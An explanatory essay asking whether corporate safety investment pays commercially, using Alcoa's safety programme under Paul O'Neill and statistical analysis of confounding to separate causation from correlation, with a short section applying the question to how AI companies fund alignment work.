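# Does safety investment pay commercially, or do well-run firms simply do both?

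## The claim that safety pays and the other explanations

Safety investment here means the money, staff, computing power or time that a firm gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. Installing a guard rail counts, and so does postponing a product launch by a month. Companies with good safety records often earn good returns. A common explanation is that safety pays, meaning that a firm earns back more than it spends on preventing harm. It could also be that well-run firms do both things well, or that only profitable firms can afford to be careful. Anyone who hopes that markets will supply enough safety needs to know which explanation is right.

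The most common example used to show that safety pays is Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, under Paul O'Neill, who became its chief executive in June 1987.

### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

When O'Neill introduced himself to Wall Street investors and analysts in October 1987, he said he wanted zero worker injuries. When people asked about inventories and capital ratios, he told them to look at the injury figures. Charles Duhigg tells the story in his 2012 book, *The Power of Habit*, excerpted in the Huffington Post. He found an investor who had rushed out and told his 20 largest clients to sell, and who later called it the worst advice of his career. Alcoa's profits reached a record within a year. By the time O'Neill retired in 2000, the company's annual net income was five times what it had been before he came, and its market value had risen by $27 billion.

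Injuries fell even more steeply. The usual measure is the lost-workday rate, which is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 full-time employees) that make someone miss at least a day of work. The rate fell from 1.86 in 1987 to 0.14 in February 2001, according to figures O'Neill showed at a conference that the trade magazine ISHN covered in *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001). Alcoa (2003) gave the 2001 rate for US industry as 1.8.

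O'Neill used ordinary management routines but enforced them unusually strictly. The heads of 26 business units had to telephone him personally whenever someone in their unit lost a workday to injury. Supervisors had to fix hazards the same day rather than leave them for next year's budget. Workers got his home number to use if their managers ignored a safety problem. In an interview on the patient-safety website PSNet, *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017), he added that the company aimed to analyse each incident and send the remedy to every plant in the world within four days.

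This could also plausibly have made money by prompting workers to share ideas that weren't about safety. O'Neill told Duhigg that workers did call, but they wanted to talk about other ideas. At a plant that made aluminium siding for houses, executives kept guessing wrong about which colours would sell. A low-level employee proposed grouping the painting machines so that the plant could switch pigments faster, and profits on siding doubled within a year. He had had the idea for a decade. An executive whom Duhigg quotes in the Huffington Post excerpt said the employee finally told management because it kept asking for safety suggestions.

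The price of aluminium complicates what so far looks like a strong case. The average US price of ingot, the raw metal, rose from 56 cents a pound in 1986 to 72 cents in 1987 and 110 cents in 1988, the year of the record profit. In its fact book for 1989, Alcoa gave higher prices as one reason for its growth in earnings. The price then fell, and the company's annual filing for 1994, Alcoa (1995), shows what happened to profit.

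| Year | US ingot price (cents per pound) | Alcoa's net income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 110 | 861 |
| 1989 | 88 | 945 |
| 1990 | 74 | 295 |
| 1991 | 59 | 63 |
| 1992 | 58 | −1,139 |
| 1993 | 53 | 5 |
| 1994 | 71 | 375 |

Changes in accounting rules produced nearly all of the 1992 loss, and $300 million of the 1994 profit came from a single deal with an Australian mining company. Even without such items, the results do not fit the pattern. On Alcoa's own adjusted figures, profit in 1993 was $79 million, less than a tenth of what it had been in 1989.

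Injuries fell throughout this period. Alcoa's 2003 statement reported a lost-workday rate of 0.121, an 85 percent improvement on 1992, which implies a 1992 rate of about 0.8. Injuries had therefore more than halved in O'Neill's first five years, while profit rose to a record and then fell almost to nothing. Any effect of safety on Alcoa's earnings was much smaller than that of the metal price.

Ending the comparison in 2000 also makes the case for safety look stronger. Alcoa notes in its later accounts that it bought two large companies that year, Reynolds Metals and Cordant Technologies. Its total assets rose from $17 billion to nearly $32 billion in the same year, and some of the fivefold growth in income therefore came from acquisitions. In 2002, when the metal price was lower, Alcoa reported net income of $420 million, less than half the 1988 figure, although the injury rate had hardly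 changed. Alcoa (2014) called 2013 its safest year ever, with no employee deaths, but it reported a net loss of $2.3 billion for that year, or a profit of $357 million without special items.

Safety may still have raised Alcoa's profits. With its 1987 injury rate, the company might have lost a great deal of money in 1993. But nobody can observe Alcoa over the same years without O'Neill's programme, and swings in the metal price are large enough to hide almost any effect the programme had. An internal estimate of the savings might have helped a little, but O'Neill prevented one. ISHN reported that he told his finance staff he would fire anyone who tried to calculate what safety saved, because he did not want employees to think of it as a scheme for cutting costs.

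Alcoa also started ahead of most firms. O'Neill told PSNet that it was already in the top 20 percent or so when he arrived. William O'Rourke, a former Alcoa executive, went further in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012), saying it had always been a leader among manufacturers. It may therefore have had managers, equipment and habits that other companies lack, and what worked for it may not work for them.

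### Four explanations for one pattern

Suppose, then, that researchers look at many companies and find that the safer ones earn more. At least four things could be going on.

Safety may raise profit directly, because an injury stops a production line and the firm has to pay compensation and train a replacement. O'Neill's favourite precedent was DuPont, which began as a gunpowder maker. He told PSNet that the company concluded it was better to prevent explosions than to rebuild the works after each one. The siding plant suggests that safety can also raise profit indirectly, because workers who learn that managers listen about hazards start to speak up about everything else.

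Good management may raise both safety and profits. Researchers use "management practices" to mean routines for monitoring operations, setting targets and rewarding or training people. A firm that is good at these will probably have fewer accidents and also waste less metal, with neither result causing the other. O'Neill leaned towards this view. He called workplace safety a "leading indicator" of whether an organisation was on its way to being excellent at everything, and an indicator need not be a cause. The siding story fits this explanation about as well as the previous one, since the money came from a working channel for suggestions, and safety only prompted Alcoa to open it. Alcoa had other such channels. Its 1989 fact book describes an eight-step quality programme, unconnected with injuries, under which managers had to respond to every recommendation from staff. If management is the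 common cause, a rival that copied Alcoa's guard rails without changing its own management might have fewer injuries but should not expect the profits.

Causation may run in reverse, with profits paying for safety. Safety investment costs money now and brings its benefits later, so it is easier for firms with spare cash. Alcoa had plenty of cash when O'Neill's programme was starting, with its operations bringing in $1.7 billion in 1988 and nearly $2 billion in 1989. Injuries there kept falling after the profits had gone, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But equipment and training bought in the good years could still have been preventing injuries in the bad ones.

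Finally, observers may rate successful firms as safe. People who know that a company is doing well tend to think well of its culture, its leaders and its care for staff, which psychologists call the halo effect. This matters most when safety is measured by reputation or survey answers. Injury counts are less open to this bias, though firms do their own counting. O'Neill recalled asking friends at a large hospital group for its lost-workday rate. They took about three weeks to produce a figure, and he did not believe it. A similar bias affects which companies become famous examples. If the ingot price had halved in 1988 instead of soaring, the investor who told his clients to sell would have looked shrewd even if O'Neill had done everything the same, and management books would probably not tell the story now.

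Several of these explanations are probably true to some degree at most firms, but they imply different results when a firm spends more on safety, for whatever reason. If safety raises profit, the firm should later earn more. If management or prior profit explains the pattern, the firm's profit should not rise, or should rise by much less than a comparison between firms would suggest. How far that comparison overstates the gain depends on how strongly management affects both safety and profit, and one can calculate it.

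### Three meanings of "safety pays"

Even if safety raises profit, how much firms will spend on it remains an open question. People use "safety pays" to make three different claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

- The average claim: a typical safety programme, taken as a whole, earns back its cost.
- The next-dollar claim: a firm that spent one dollar more on safety than it does now would earn that dollar back.
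- The sufficiency claim: firms that seek only profit will buy as much safety as society needs.

Suppose a chemical plant can spend up to $3 million a year on safety, a million at a time (the numbers are invented). The first million prevents stoppages and injuries that would have cost the firm $3 million. The second million addresses less urgent hazards and saves the firm $1.2 million. The third saves the firm only $0.4 million, but it also prevents leaks that would have done $5 million of damage to people downwind, who would never get compensation from the firm.

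A firm that seeks profit spends $2 million on safety and stops. An auditor will find that the programme returns $4.2 million, and can truthfully report that safety pays. The average claim is therefore true, but the next-dollar claim is false because a third million would lose the firm $0.6 million. The sufficiency claim is badly false, because the firm has turned down a chance to prevent $5.4 million of harm for $1 million.

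The private return on a safety investment is what the firm earns from it. The social return is what the investment is worth to everyone, including the firm. The two differ when there is external harm, meaning damage to others that the firm does not pay for. In the example, the private return on the third million is $0.4 million and the social return is $5.4 million. No amount of evidence about the auditor's figure would reveal this difference.

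According to ISHN, O'Neill held that zero injuries was the only legitimate goal and that a company could never say it had reached diminishing returns. This is an attractive moral position, but it commits a company to keep spending on safety whether or not the spending pays. If Alcoa lived up to it, then Alcoa is a poor guide to what a company would do if it cared only about profit.

Alcoa and DuPont are also favourable cases for the claim that safety pays. The people at risk were mostly employees, and accidents interrupted the firms' own production, so the firms bore much of the cost. Injuries were also frequent enough to measure. But a lost-workday rate mainly measures common injuries, and a low rate does not rule out rare, severe ones. Alcoa's injury rates were already below the industry average when O'Neill arrived, according to ISHN. About six months later, Duhigg writes in the Huffington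 Post excerpt, a machine at an Arizona plant killed a young worker who had jumped over a safety wall to clear a jam.

### Why the answer matters for AI

AI companies face a similar choice. Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems act as intended, including when nobody can check them. It uses skilled staff and computing power that could otherwise make products more capable, and it can delay a release. Some of it improves the product, since customers do not want a system that ignores their instructions. Some of it guards against harm that would fall mostly on people who are neither customers nor employees, and for that work the chemical plant may be a better comparison than the aluminium smelter.

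Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, maintains that safety and commercial success go together. If this is true as the sufficiency claim states it, competition will lead companies to fund alignment work without outside help, and a company that neglects it will lose business to one that doesn't. If it is true only on average, competition will lead companies to fund some alignment work and then stop, perhaps well short of what the public would want.

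If good management produces both safety and revenue, a careful AI company's success gives its competitors a reason to hire better managers, but little reason to enlarge their alignment teams. If profits fund safety, alignment budgets will depend on revenue and investors' patience, and a price war could shrink them just when companies are rushing to release new systems. In either case, someone other than the customer, such as a government or shareholders willing to earn less, would have to pay for the missing alignment work, or the law would have to require it.

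## How a correlation between safety and profit can arise without cause

Suppose that good management makes firms both safer and more profitable. Two equations are enough to describe this:

profit = bS + gM + u

S = dM + e

Here S is how safe a firm is and M is how well managed it is. The dispute over whether safety pays is about b, the extra profit a firm would get from becoming one unit safer while its management stayed the same. One more unit of management quality adds g to profit and d to safety. The terms u and e cover everything else, such as luck and metal prices, and are assumed to be unrelated to management and to each other.

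A researcher who cannot observe M can only compare the profits of safer and less safe firms. The usual tool is a regression, which fits a straight line to the data. Its slope is the covariance of profit and safety (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of safety (how much it differs between firms). By the first equation, the covariance of profit and safety is b Var(S) + g Cov(M, S). By the second, Cov(M, S) is d Var(M). Dividing by Var(S) gives

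slope = b + g d Var(M) / Var(S)

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if management has no effect on profit or no effect on safety.

An invented example shows how large it can be. Let M and S each have a variance of 1, so that one unit is roughly the gap between an average firm and one that beats 84 percent of the others. Let g be 2 points of profit margin and d be 0.8. If safety does nothing for profit (b = 0), the slope is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Firms that are one unit safer earn 1.6 points more on average, but only because they are on average 0.8 units better managed, so a firm that became safer without improving its management would not earn more.

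If each unit of safety costs the firm half a point of margin (b = −0.5), the slope is still positive, at 1.1. A firm that bought a unit of safety on this evidence would expect to gain 1.1 points but lose half a point. Safety would have to cost more than 1.6 points per unit before the safer firms looked less profitable than the rest.

The bias can also run the other way. When demand is high, a plant may run its lines faster and put off maintenance, which raises both profits and injuries. For demand, g is positive and d is negative, so a comparison between firms makes safety look less profitable than it is. The formula therefore doesn't show that safety fails to pay. A slope of 1.6 would appear if safety had no effect on profit, but also if safety earned 1.6 points and management had no effect.

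### Controlling for management

One remedy is to add a management score to the regression, so that it compares firms with the same score. If the score measured management perfectly, the slope would equal b, but scores come from surveys, which are noisy.

Suppose half of the variance in the score is noise. Among firms with the same score, management quality M still has a variance of 0.5, safety has a variance of 0.68, and the covariance of the two is 0.4. So a firm that is one unit safer than others with its score is 0.4 / 0.68 = 0.59 units better managed, and it earns 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 points more. Controlling for the score therefore removes only about a quarter of the bias.

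Controlling for the management score removes so little because, in this example, a firm's safety record is more closely correlated with its true management quality (0.8) than the score is (0.71). In general, if r is the score's reliability (the share of its variance that isn't noise) and safety and true quality each have variance 1, the slope on safety is b + gd(1 − r) / (1 − rd²).

| Management score in the regression | Slope if safety does nothing (b = 0) | Slope if safety costs half a point (b = −0.5) |
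|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| Half noise | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| One-fifth noise | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| One-tenth noise | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| No noise | 0 | −0.50 |

By the usual standards of psychology, a score that is one-fifth noise is good. But even when researchers use a score that accurate to control for management quality, a safety programme that loses money can look slightly profitable. Controlling for management is therefore a weak defence against confounding unless the researchers also report how accurately they measured it.

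Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise in hot weather, and in the paper's simulated data the correlation between them was 0.49. It disappeared when the researchers controlled for the recorded temperature. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths.

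Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error around the wrong number and makes the false result more likely to pass a significance test. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that with 30,000 observations, fairly weak correlations and measures with a reliability of 0.4, the chance of a false finding was 76 percent, when it should be 5 percent. They also found that moderately reliable measures could produce more false findings than very unreliable ones. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traces that result to an assumption that the control and the supposed cause are equally noisy. If only the control is noisy, more noise always leaves more of the spurious association.

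One response is to test whether the observed slope differs from the value expected if there is no real effect, rather than from zero. *The new accounting for expected adjusted effect test (AEAE test)* gives a formula for this value, which accounts for the association that remains after adjusting for a noisy control. For the example above, the formula again gives 1.18. This is a sensible standard, but it tends to miss more real effects than the ordinary test, and the researcher has to know how noisy the control is.

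Better measurement would not solve a further problem. Zoh and colleagues point out that the correlations look exactly the same whether the control affects the supposed cause or the supposed cause affects the control. Suppose a safety programme improves management, as Alcoa's may have done when it got workers to speak up about paint machines. Controlling for management would then remove part of safety's effect on profit. The same regression overstates that effect if management drives safety but understates it if safety improves management, and its data cannot show which is the case.

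### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Researchers who cannot measure a hidden factor can still estimate how strong it would need to be to explain their result. Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) developed a way to do this in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, a study of Catholic high schools in the United States. Pupils at these schools were more likely to graduate, but they also came from richer families and had better grades beforehand. The economists measured how strongly these observed advantages were associated with attending a Catholic school, and used that as a yardstick for the advantages they could not observe.

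Hidden advantages would have had to be 3.55 times as strong as the observed ones to explain the whole effect on graduation, which the researchers thought highly unlikely. To explain the whole effect on college attendance, they would have had to be only 1.43 times as strong. When the researchers assumed that hidden and observed advantages were equally strong, the estimated effect on graduation fell from 8 percentage points to 5, and the effect on college attendance fell from 15 points to 2 or 3.

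The yardstick makes the strong assumptions that the observed variables are like a random draw from all the factors that affect the outcome, and that there are so many of these factors that none dominates. Altonji and colleagues had each pupil's test scores, grades, behaviour and family background, and argued that the factors they hadn't measured probably mattered less than those they had. That is much harder to argue for safety and profit. A typical list of controls would include a firm's size, industry and debts, but the main concern is management, which may well dominate the rest.

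A common informal check is to add controls and see whether the slope moves. If it barely changes, people conclude that hidden factors are unimportant. Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows why this is unsafe: a useless control also leaves the slope unchanged. She therefore scales the movement in the slope by the movement in R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression explains. If hidden and observed factors are equally related to the supposed cause, her simplified formula is

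adjusted slope = slope with controls − (slope without controls − slope with controls) × (Rmax − R-squared with controls) / (R-squared with controls − R-squared without controls)

Rmax is the R-squared the regression would have if it also included the hidden factors. Nobody knows its value, so Oster looked for a rule of thumb. She found that at least 90 percent of the results she took from randomised studies in leading journals would survive if Rmax were set at 1.3 times the R-squared with controls. Only about 45 percent of the non-randomised results she examined survived the same standard.

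In the management example, the adjusted slope is sensitive to that ceiling. With b = 0, safety alone explains 2.56 units of the variance in profit, safety and the noisy score together explain 2.94, and adding true management quality would bring the total to 4. (The formula works with these amounts as well as with shares.) With the true ceiling of 4, the adjusted slope is 0, which is correct. With the 1.3 rule, the ceiling is 3.82 and the adjusted slope is 0.20. Safety would pass the test although it has no effect on profit, because the true ceiling is 1.36 times the explained variance instead of 1.3. The example is also a favourable case for the method, since it satisfies the equal-selection assumption exactly.

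Many researchers instead report how strong hidden selection would have to be, relative to observed selection, to make the effect zero. They usually treat an answer above 1 as reassuring. But Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that on Oster's measure, much weaker hidden selection can turn a positive effect negative without passing through zero. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, the ratio needed to reach zero was 32 in absolute value, but the ratio needed to flip the sign was 0.586. They prove that the second number can never exceed 1 unless the researcher also limits how large the bias may be. This matters for safety because the main dispute is over the sign of the effect. In the example, a true loss of half a point looked like a gain of 1.1.

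Oster's basic set-up also assumes that the controls are unrelated to the hidden factor, but a management score is obviously related to management. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022) offers a method that drops this assumption. When they used it to reanalyse a study of how life on the American frontier shaped later attitudes, the findings from questionnaires were often fragile, while those from elections and property taxes held up. There are now several measures of hidden selection, and their companion paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025), notes that researchers cannot tell from the data alone which one is right. Bounds are useful because they make researchers state how much hidden selection they are willing to rule out, though someone still has to argue that the amount is reasonable.

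### When profit comes first

Reverse causation can also produce the correlation, without any hidden factor. Suppose safety has no effect on profit, but firms spend part of any spare money on it (economists call spare money and staff time "slack"). Suppose also that profit margins have a variance of 4 and that each extra point of margin makes a firm 0.2 units safer. If the variance of safety is again 1, the regression of profit on safety has a slope of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Each extra unit of safety therefore appears to add 0.8 points of margin, even though the effect runs only from profit to safety.

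Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, tried to use timing to separate the two directions of causation. They scored large American companies on areas such as employee relations, product characteristics and the environment. Companies with higher scores tended to have better financial results both before and after the scoring, and they concluded that profit funds good conduct and good conduct raises profit, in a "virtuous circle". *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, which followed 624 listed American companies from 2001 to 2007, also found that earlier financial performance raised later social performance.

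Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however. If management quality changes slowly, then in the two-equation model a safe firm had above-average profits last year and will have them again next year. The slope is 1.6 in both directions, even though neither safety nor profit affects the other. Stable differences in management would therefore also produce the pattern that Waddock and Graves found.

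### Survivors and halos

The correlation can also arise because failed firms drop out of the data. Suppose half of all firms have a good product and earn 6 points of margin before safety costs, while the other half earn 1. Being careful costs 2 points and is unrelated to product quality. Careful firms then earn either 4 or −1, and careless ones earn either 6 or 1. If the loss-making firms close, the surviving careful firms earn 4 on average and the careless ones 3.5. Safety then appears to raise profit, even though it reduced every careful firm's margin by 2 points.

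Survivorship bias can also hide the value of safety. If a disaster bankrupts a careless firm and the firm drops out of the database, the careless firms that remain are those that have been lucky so far. A study of the survivors will then miss the largest losses that safety could have prevented.

Even when a study includes every firm, the halo effect can make successful firms look safer than they are. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920 and finds the effect throughout business journalism. Observers praised Cisco in the late 1990s for its strategy and attention to customers. When the technology bubble burst, they criticised both, though Rosenzweig argues that the company had hardly changed.

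In an experiment, Barry Staw told some groups that they had done well at a task and others that they had done badly, though they had all performed about equally. Members of the supposedly successful groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. Employees surveyed after a record year could easily overrate their company's safety culture in the same way.

Rosenzweig thinks this undermines several famous management books. For *Built to Last*, Jim Collins and Jerry Porras paired 18 outstanding companies with 18 merely good ones from the same industries, and read thousands of documents about them. The pairing did not remove the halo effect, because much of the material came from journalists and managers who knew which companies had succeeded. In the five years after the study, profitability improved at 5 of the 18 outstanding companies and fell at 11. That decline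 is weaker evidence for the halo effect than it might seem, because companies chosen for outstanding results have usually had some luck and tend to fall back anyway. But Rosenzweig's basic point holds without it, since reading more documents doesn't help if the errors all favour successful firms.

Professional ratings can have this problem too. Refinitiv sells ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared Refinitiv's historical ratings as downloaded in 2018 and in 2020, and found that Refinitiv had rewritten many of them in ways related to firms' past performance. Firms with higher scores had better share returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. This may not be a simple halo effect, because *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"* (Liang, 2021) noted that the link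 with past performance ran in different directions for different parts of the score. The rewriting is still a good reason to ask when somebody recorded a safety rating and what they knew at the time.

### What each research design removes

Comparing different firms in the same year is the easiest study design, but also the most vulnerable to correlations that aren't causal. Controlling for industry and size removes only the differences that those variables measure. The remaining correlation between safety and profit can still reflect management quality, financial slack, survivorship bias or halo effects.

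Following one firm over time removes the effect of anything about it that stays constant. If management never changed, estimates of the relationship between safety and profit based on changes within each firm would be free of management bias. Comparing the firm with others in the same years also removes the effect of shared shocks, such as a jump in the price of aluminium. But management does change, often at the same time as safety. Alcoa got a new chief executive and a new safety programme together, so no amount of data on Alcoa alone could separate their effects. Even with both comparisons, a profitable year can also improve safety by paying for new equipment.

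Comparing a firm with itself over time can also miss real effects. *Familial confounding or measurement error?* simulated comparisons between siblings, which work in much the same way. The true effect was 0.3, but the estimated effect was zero when 40 percent of the variance in the supposed cause was noise and the siblings' measured values had a correlation of 0.6. The siblings' true values were identical, so their measured values differed only because of noise. At a small plant, the injury count may change from year to year mostly by luck, so a failure of those changes to predict profit would be weak evidence that safety has no commercial value.

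Matching pairs each safe firm with a less safe one that resembles it in characteristics such as size and industry. This avoids comparing a steel mill with a bank, and it doesn't assume that every relationship is linear. But two firms can match on everything in the database and still have very different managers. Matching also can't show whether safety or profit came first. *SOE's ESG Performance on Financial Flexibility* (2025), a study of companies on the Hong Kong stock market, acknowledges that firms with more financial flexibility can afford better ESG scores, and uses matching to address this. The association remained after matching, but it would also have remained if financial flexibility had led to the better scores.

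An event study measures how far a company's share price moves in the days around some news, beyond what the wider market would predict. This largely removes slow-moving differences between firms, because investors already knew about them. But news about safety usually also carries other information about the firm. After an explosion, the share price falls by more than the explosion costs if investors conclude that the company is badly run in general, and by less if they half expected the accident. The share price also reflects only what shareholders lose, so an event study does not measure harm to others that the firm will never pay for.

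Cut-off designs compare cases just above and just below the point where a rule starts to apply. Suppose inspectors visit every plant whose injury rate is above 5. Plants at 4.9 and 5.1 are probably about equally well managed, so a later difference between them is good evidence of the effect of inspection. The comparison removes even hidden differences, as long as plants can't choose their side of the cut-off. However, managers who know the rule have a reason to underreport injuries. The result also applies only to plants near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about very safe or very dangerous ones.

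In a natural experiment, an outside event or rule changes safety at certain firms for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. In the earlier example, each unit of safety lowers a firm's profit margin by half a point. If a new law causes such a change and makes some firms 0.5 units safer, their margins fall by 0.25 points relative to the others. Dividing that change by the change in safety gives −0.5, the true effect, whereas a simple comparison gave 1.1. This method works only if the law affects profit solely through safety. If the law also brings fines and paperwork, the estimate includes their cost.

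What the experiment changed also matters. Refinitiv revised its scoring method in 2020, which moved companies' ESG scores even though their conduct had not changed. *Do Firms Care about ESG Ratings?* (2024) uses the revision to study whether firms respond to their ratings. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a rating, but it can't show what firms would earn from better conduct.

Random assignment makes safety investment independent of management, slack and every other prior difference between firms. With few firms, chance differences can still be large, and firms that drop out can bias the comparison. Rare disasters are a worse problem. If one firm in 1,000 has a disaster each year, researchers running a one-year trial with 1,000 firms in each group would expect only one disaster among the untreated firms, too few to detect a programme that halved the risk. Even a very large trial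 of a whole safety programme would measure only its average return. To learn whether an additional dollar of safety spending is profitable, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of spending, and few companies would agree to that.

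## What research on management practices found

Good management can explain why safer firms earn more only if it both raises profit and makes firms safer. Economists have tested the link to profit with surveys and then with a randomised trial. A study of factories' energy use offers an indirect test of the link to safety.

### Scoring management by telephone

Economists long treated management as whatever was left after accounting for a firm's workers, machines and materials. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, tried to measure it directly. They used a checklist from a consultancy, which did not fund the study, to score firms from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on 18 practices. Three practices concern operations, such as how a factory finds and fixes problems. Monitoring, targets and incentives account for five each, and the incentives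 category includes what happens to workers who do their jobs badly. None of the 18 is about safety, so a firm can't get a high score through its safety practices alone.

Managers tend to give whatever answer they think the interviewer wants. The interviewers therefore asked open questions, such as "can you tell me how you promote your employees?", and kept asking for examples until they could judge what the firm did in practice. The managers did not know they were being scored. The interviewers, graduate students at business schools, knew the firm's name and telephone number but nothing about its results, and most of the firms were too small to be in the news. This was meant to prevent a halo effect, in which knowing that a firm is successful leads an interviewer to score its management more highly. Scores still varied with the circumstances of the call (senior managers on a Friday morning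 scored highest, junior managers on a Monday afternoon lowest), and the economists adjusted for that.

Researchers interviewed plant managers at 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, with a median of 675 employees. A firm at the 75th percentile of management scores was 3.2 to 7.5 percent more productive than one at the 25th, depending on what else the researchers controlled for, and its return on capital was about 2.4 percentage points higher. Poorly managed firms were also more likely to fail in the following year, although only eight firms went bankrupt. These differences are substantial but leave most of the variation in productivity unexplained. The productivity gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity was 32 percent, and management scores accounted for 10 to 23 percent of that gap.

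To find out how noisy the scores were, the researchers interviewed 64 firms twice, with different interviewers and different managers, usually at different plants. The correlation between the two scores was 0.734. They estimated that noise made up 25 percent of the variation in firms' average scores and 42 percent of the variation for a single practice. Some of this apparent noise may reflect real differences in how plants in the same firm are run.

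The management score is impressively reliable for a 50-minute telephone call, but it is still too noisy to remove the bias that unmeasured differences in management can create. In the earlier invented example, where safety had no effect on profit, safer firms would still earn 0.77 points more after controlling for a score that is one-quarter noise. The score also omits parts of management, such as pricing and mergers.

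Managers at successful firms might also have described their practices too favourably. If so, firms whose productivity had just risen should have scored higher, but Bloom and Van Reenen found no significant link. Even at the top of the estimate's margin of error, a firm that had just become 10 percent more productive would score only about 0.04 points higher, on a scale where the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.97. This suggests that recent success did little to bias the answers, though managers at a firm that has done well for decades could still give rosier ones.

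Their attempt to establish causation is less convincing. They looked for things that affect productivity only through management, and chose competition and the practice of handing a family firm to the eldest son. Using these, they estimated an effect five times as large as in the simple comparison. But competition can surely make firms more productive in other ways, and the economists called their own assumptions "admittedly very strong".

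The method became the World Management Survey, which has collected data on almost 10,000 firms in 30 countries. Some waves include firms from earlier ones. For CEP's *Constraints on developing UK management practices* (2015), London School of Economics researchers contacted over 600 British plants in 2009 and 2010, hoping to reach the same firms as in 2004 and 2006.

### Personnel practices and past performance

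Researchers have argued for decades about whether personnel practices, such as job tests, training and pay for performance, improve firms' performance. Many studies in the 1990s found that firms with more of these practices performed better. Wright, Gardner and colleagues (2004), in *The Relationship Between HR Practices and Firm Performance*, objected that many of these studies asked firms about their current practices but measured their performance over an earlier period.

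Wright and colleagues collected data on 45 business units of a single company, so the units did not differ in ownership or company policy. Units with better personnel practices performed better afterwards. But the practices were just as strongly correlated with performance before the survey, and once the researchers controlled for past performance, the link with future performance almost vanished. They also describe a study of 366 British companies in which Guest and others found that practices predicted profitability, but not after controlling for past profitability.

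One would expect this if successful units can afford good personnel practices, but also if the practices work and have been in place for years. Suppose that good practices add one point to a unit's profit margin every year, and that four-fifths of the remaining variation in margins comes from permanent factors unrelated to the practices, such as location. Last year's margin then already includes the benefit of the practices, so a regression that controls for it will estimate their effect at only 0.2 points instead of one. With 45 units, an effect that small would be very hard to distinguish from zero. Controlling for past performance is therefore a good way to test whether a recent change in practices helped, but a poor way to test whether long-standing practices do.

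Another reply concerns measurement error. When Huselid and Becker compared firms with themselves over time, they found much smaller effects than in comparisons between firms, and the effects were not statistically significant. After they corrected for noise in the data, earlier practices seemed to predict later financial performance. Gerhart pointed out that they had corrected only one of the two estimates. With both corrected, the estimates were 0.240 between firms and 0.125 over time. If those figures are right, roughly half of the apparent effect came from lasting, unmeasured differences between firms, and the other half remained after accounting for them.

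Studies that follow firms over time have continued to give mixed results, particularly when they control for earlier performance. A study of safety and profit would have the same problem. If a firm has been careful for twenty years, its past profits already reflect that care, so controlling for them could hide a real benefit. Without that control, the study could find a benefit that doesn't exist.

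### A randomised trial in Indian textile plants

An experiment avoids this dilemma because the firms that improve their management are chosen at random. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) reports one at cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The firms were family businesses averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales. Of the 66 offered free consulting, 17 accepted. Those that refused mostly said they didn't need help or couldn't spare their senior managers for a day a week. Many large Indian firms also dislike letting outsiders in because the firms break tax, labour and safety rules, so the least safe firms may have stayed out of the trial.

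The researchers chose 14 treatment plants and 6 control plants at random. Consultants from a large international firm spent a month at each plant, diagnosing its problems and recommending changes from a list of 38 standard practices. They then spent four months at the treatment plants helping managers make the changes. Most of the changes were simple, such as recording defects by type, labelling yarn, maintaining looms before they broke down and holding daily meetings about quality. The share of the 38 practices in use rose by 37 percentage points at the treatment plants, from 26 to 63 percent, and by 12 points at the control plants.

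Defects fell by about a third. Previously, a faulty loom might have spoiled cloth for weeks, but managers who saw defect figures every day could have it repaired the next day. Yarn stocks fell by 16 percent, partly because plants found and used old yarn they hadn't known they had. The researchers first estimated that productivity rose by 11 percent and annual profit by about $230,000. They later raised these estimates to 17 percent and $325,000 per plant.

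The project cost $1.3 million, or about $75,000 for each treatment plant, but the consultants worked at half their usual rates. PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poorer countries, puts the market price at around $250,000 per firm. At that price the consulting would have paid for itself in about a year. The owners wouldn't show their accounts and admitted to underreporting profit to avoid tax, so the researchers estimated the profits from what fewer defects, less yarn and more output should have been worth. Their productivity figure also depends on such calculations, so both estimates are less certain than the fall in defects.

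An ordinary comparison would have understated the benefits of the practices in the trial. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and compared defects as plants adopted more practices, each additional percentage point of adoption went with 0.6 percent fewer defects, which was not statistically significant. Using the random assignment, they estimated a fall of 2 percent. The consultants had noticed that plants with worsening quality were often the keenest to change, which would make the practices look less useful than they were. Firms may well treat safety the same way. If they hire safety staff after a run of accidents, a comparison over time will understate what the staff achieve.

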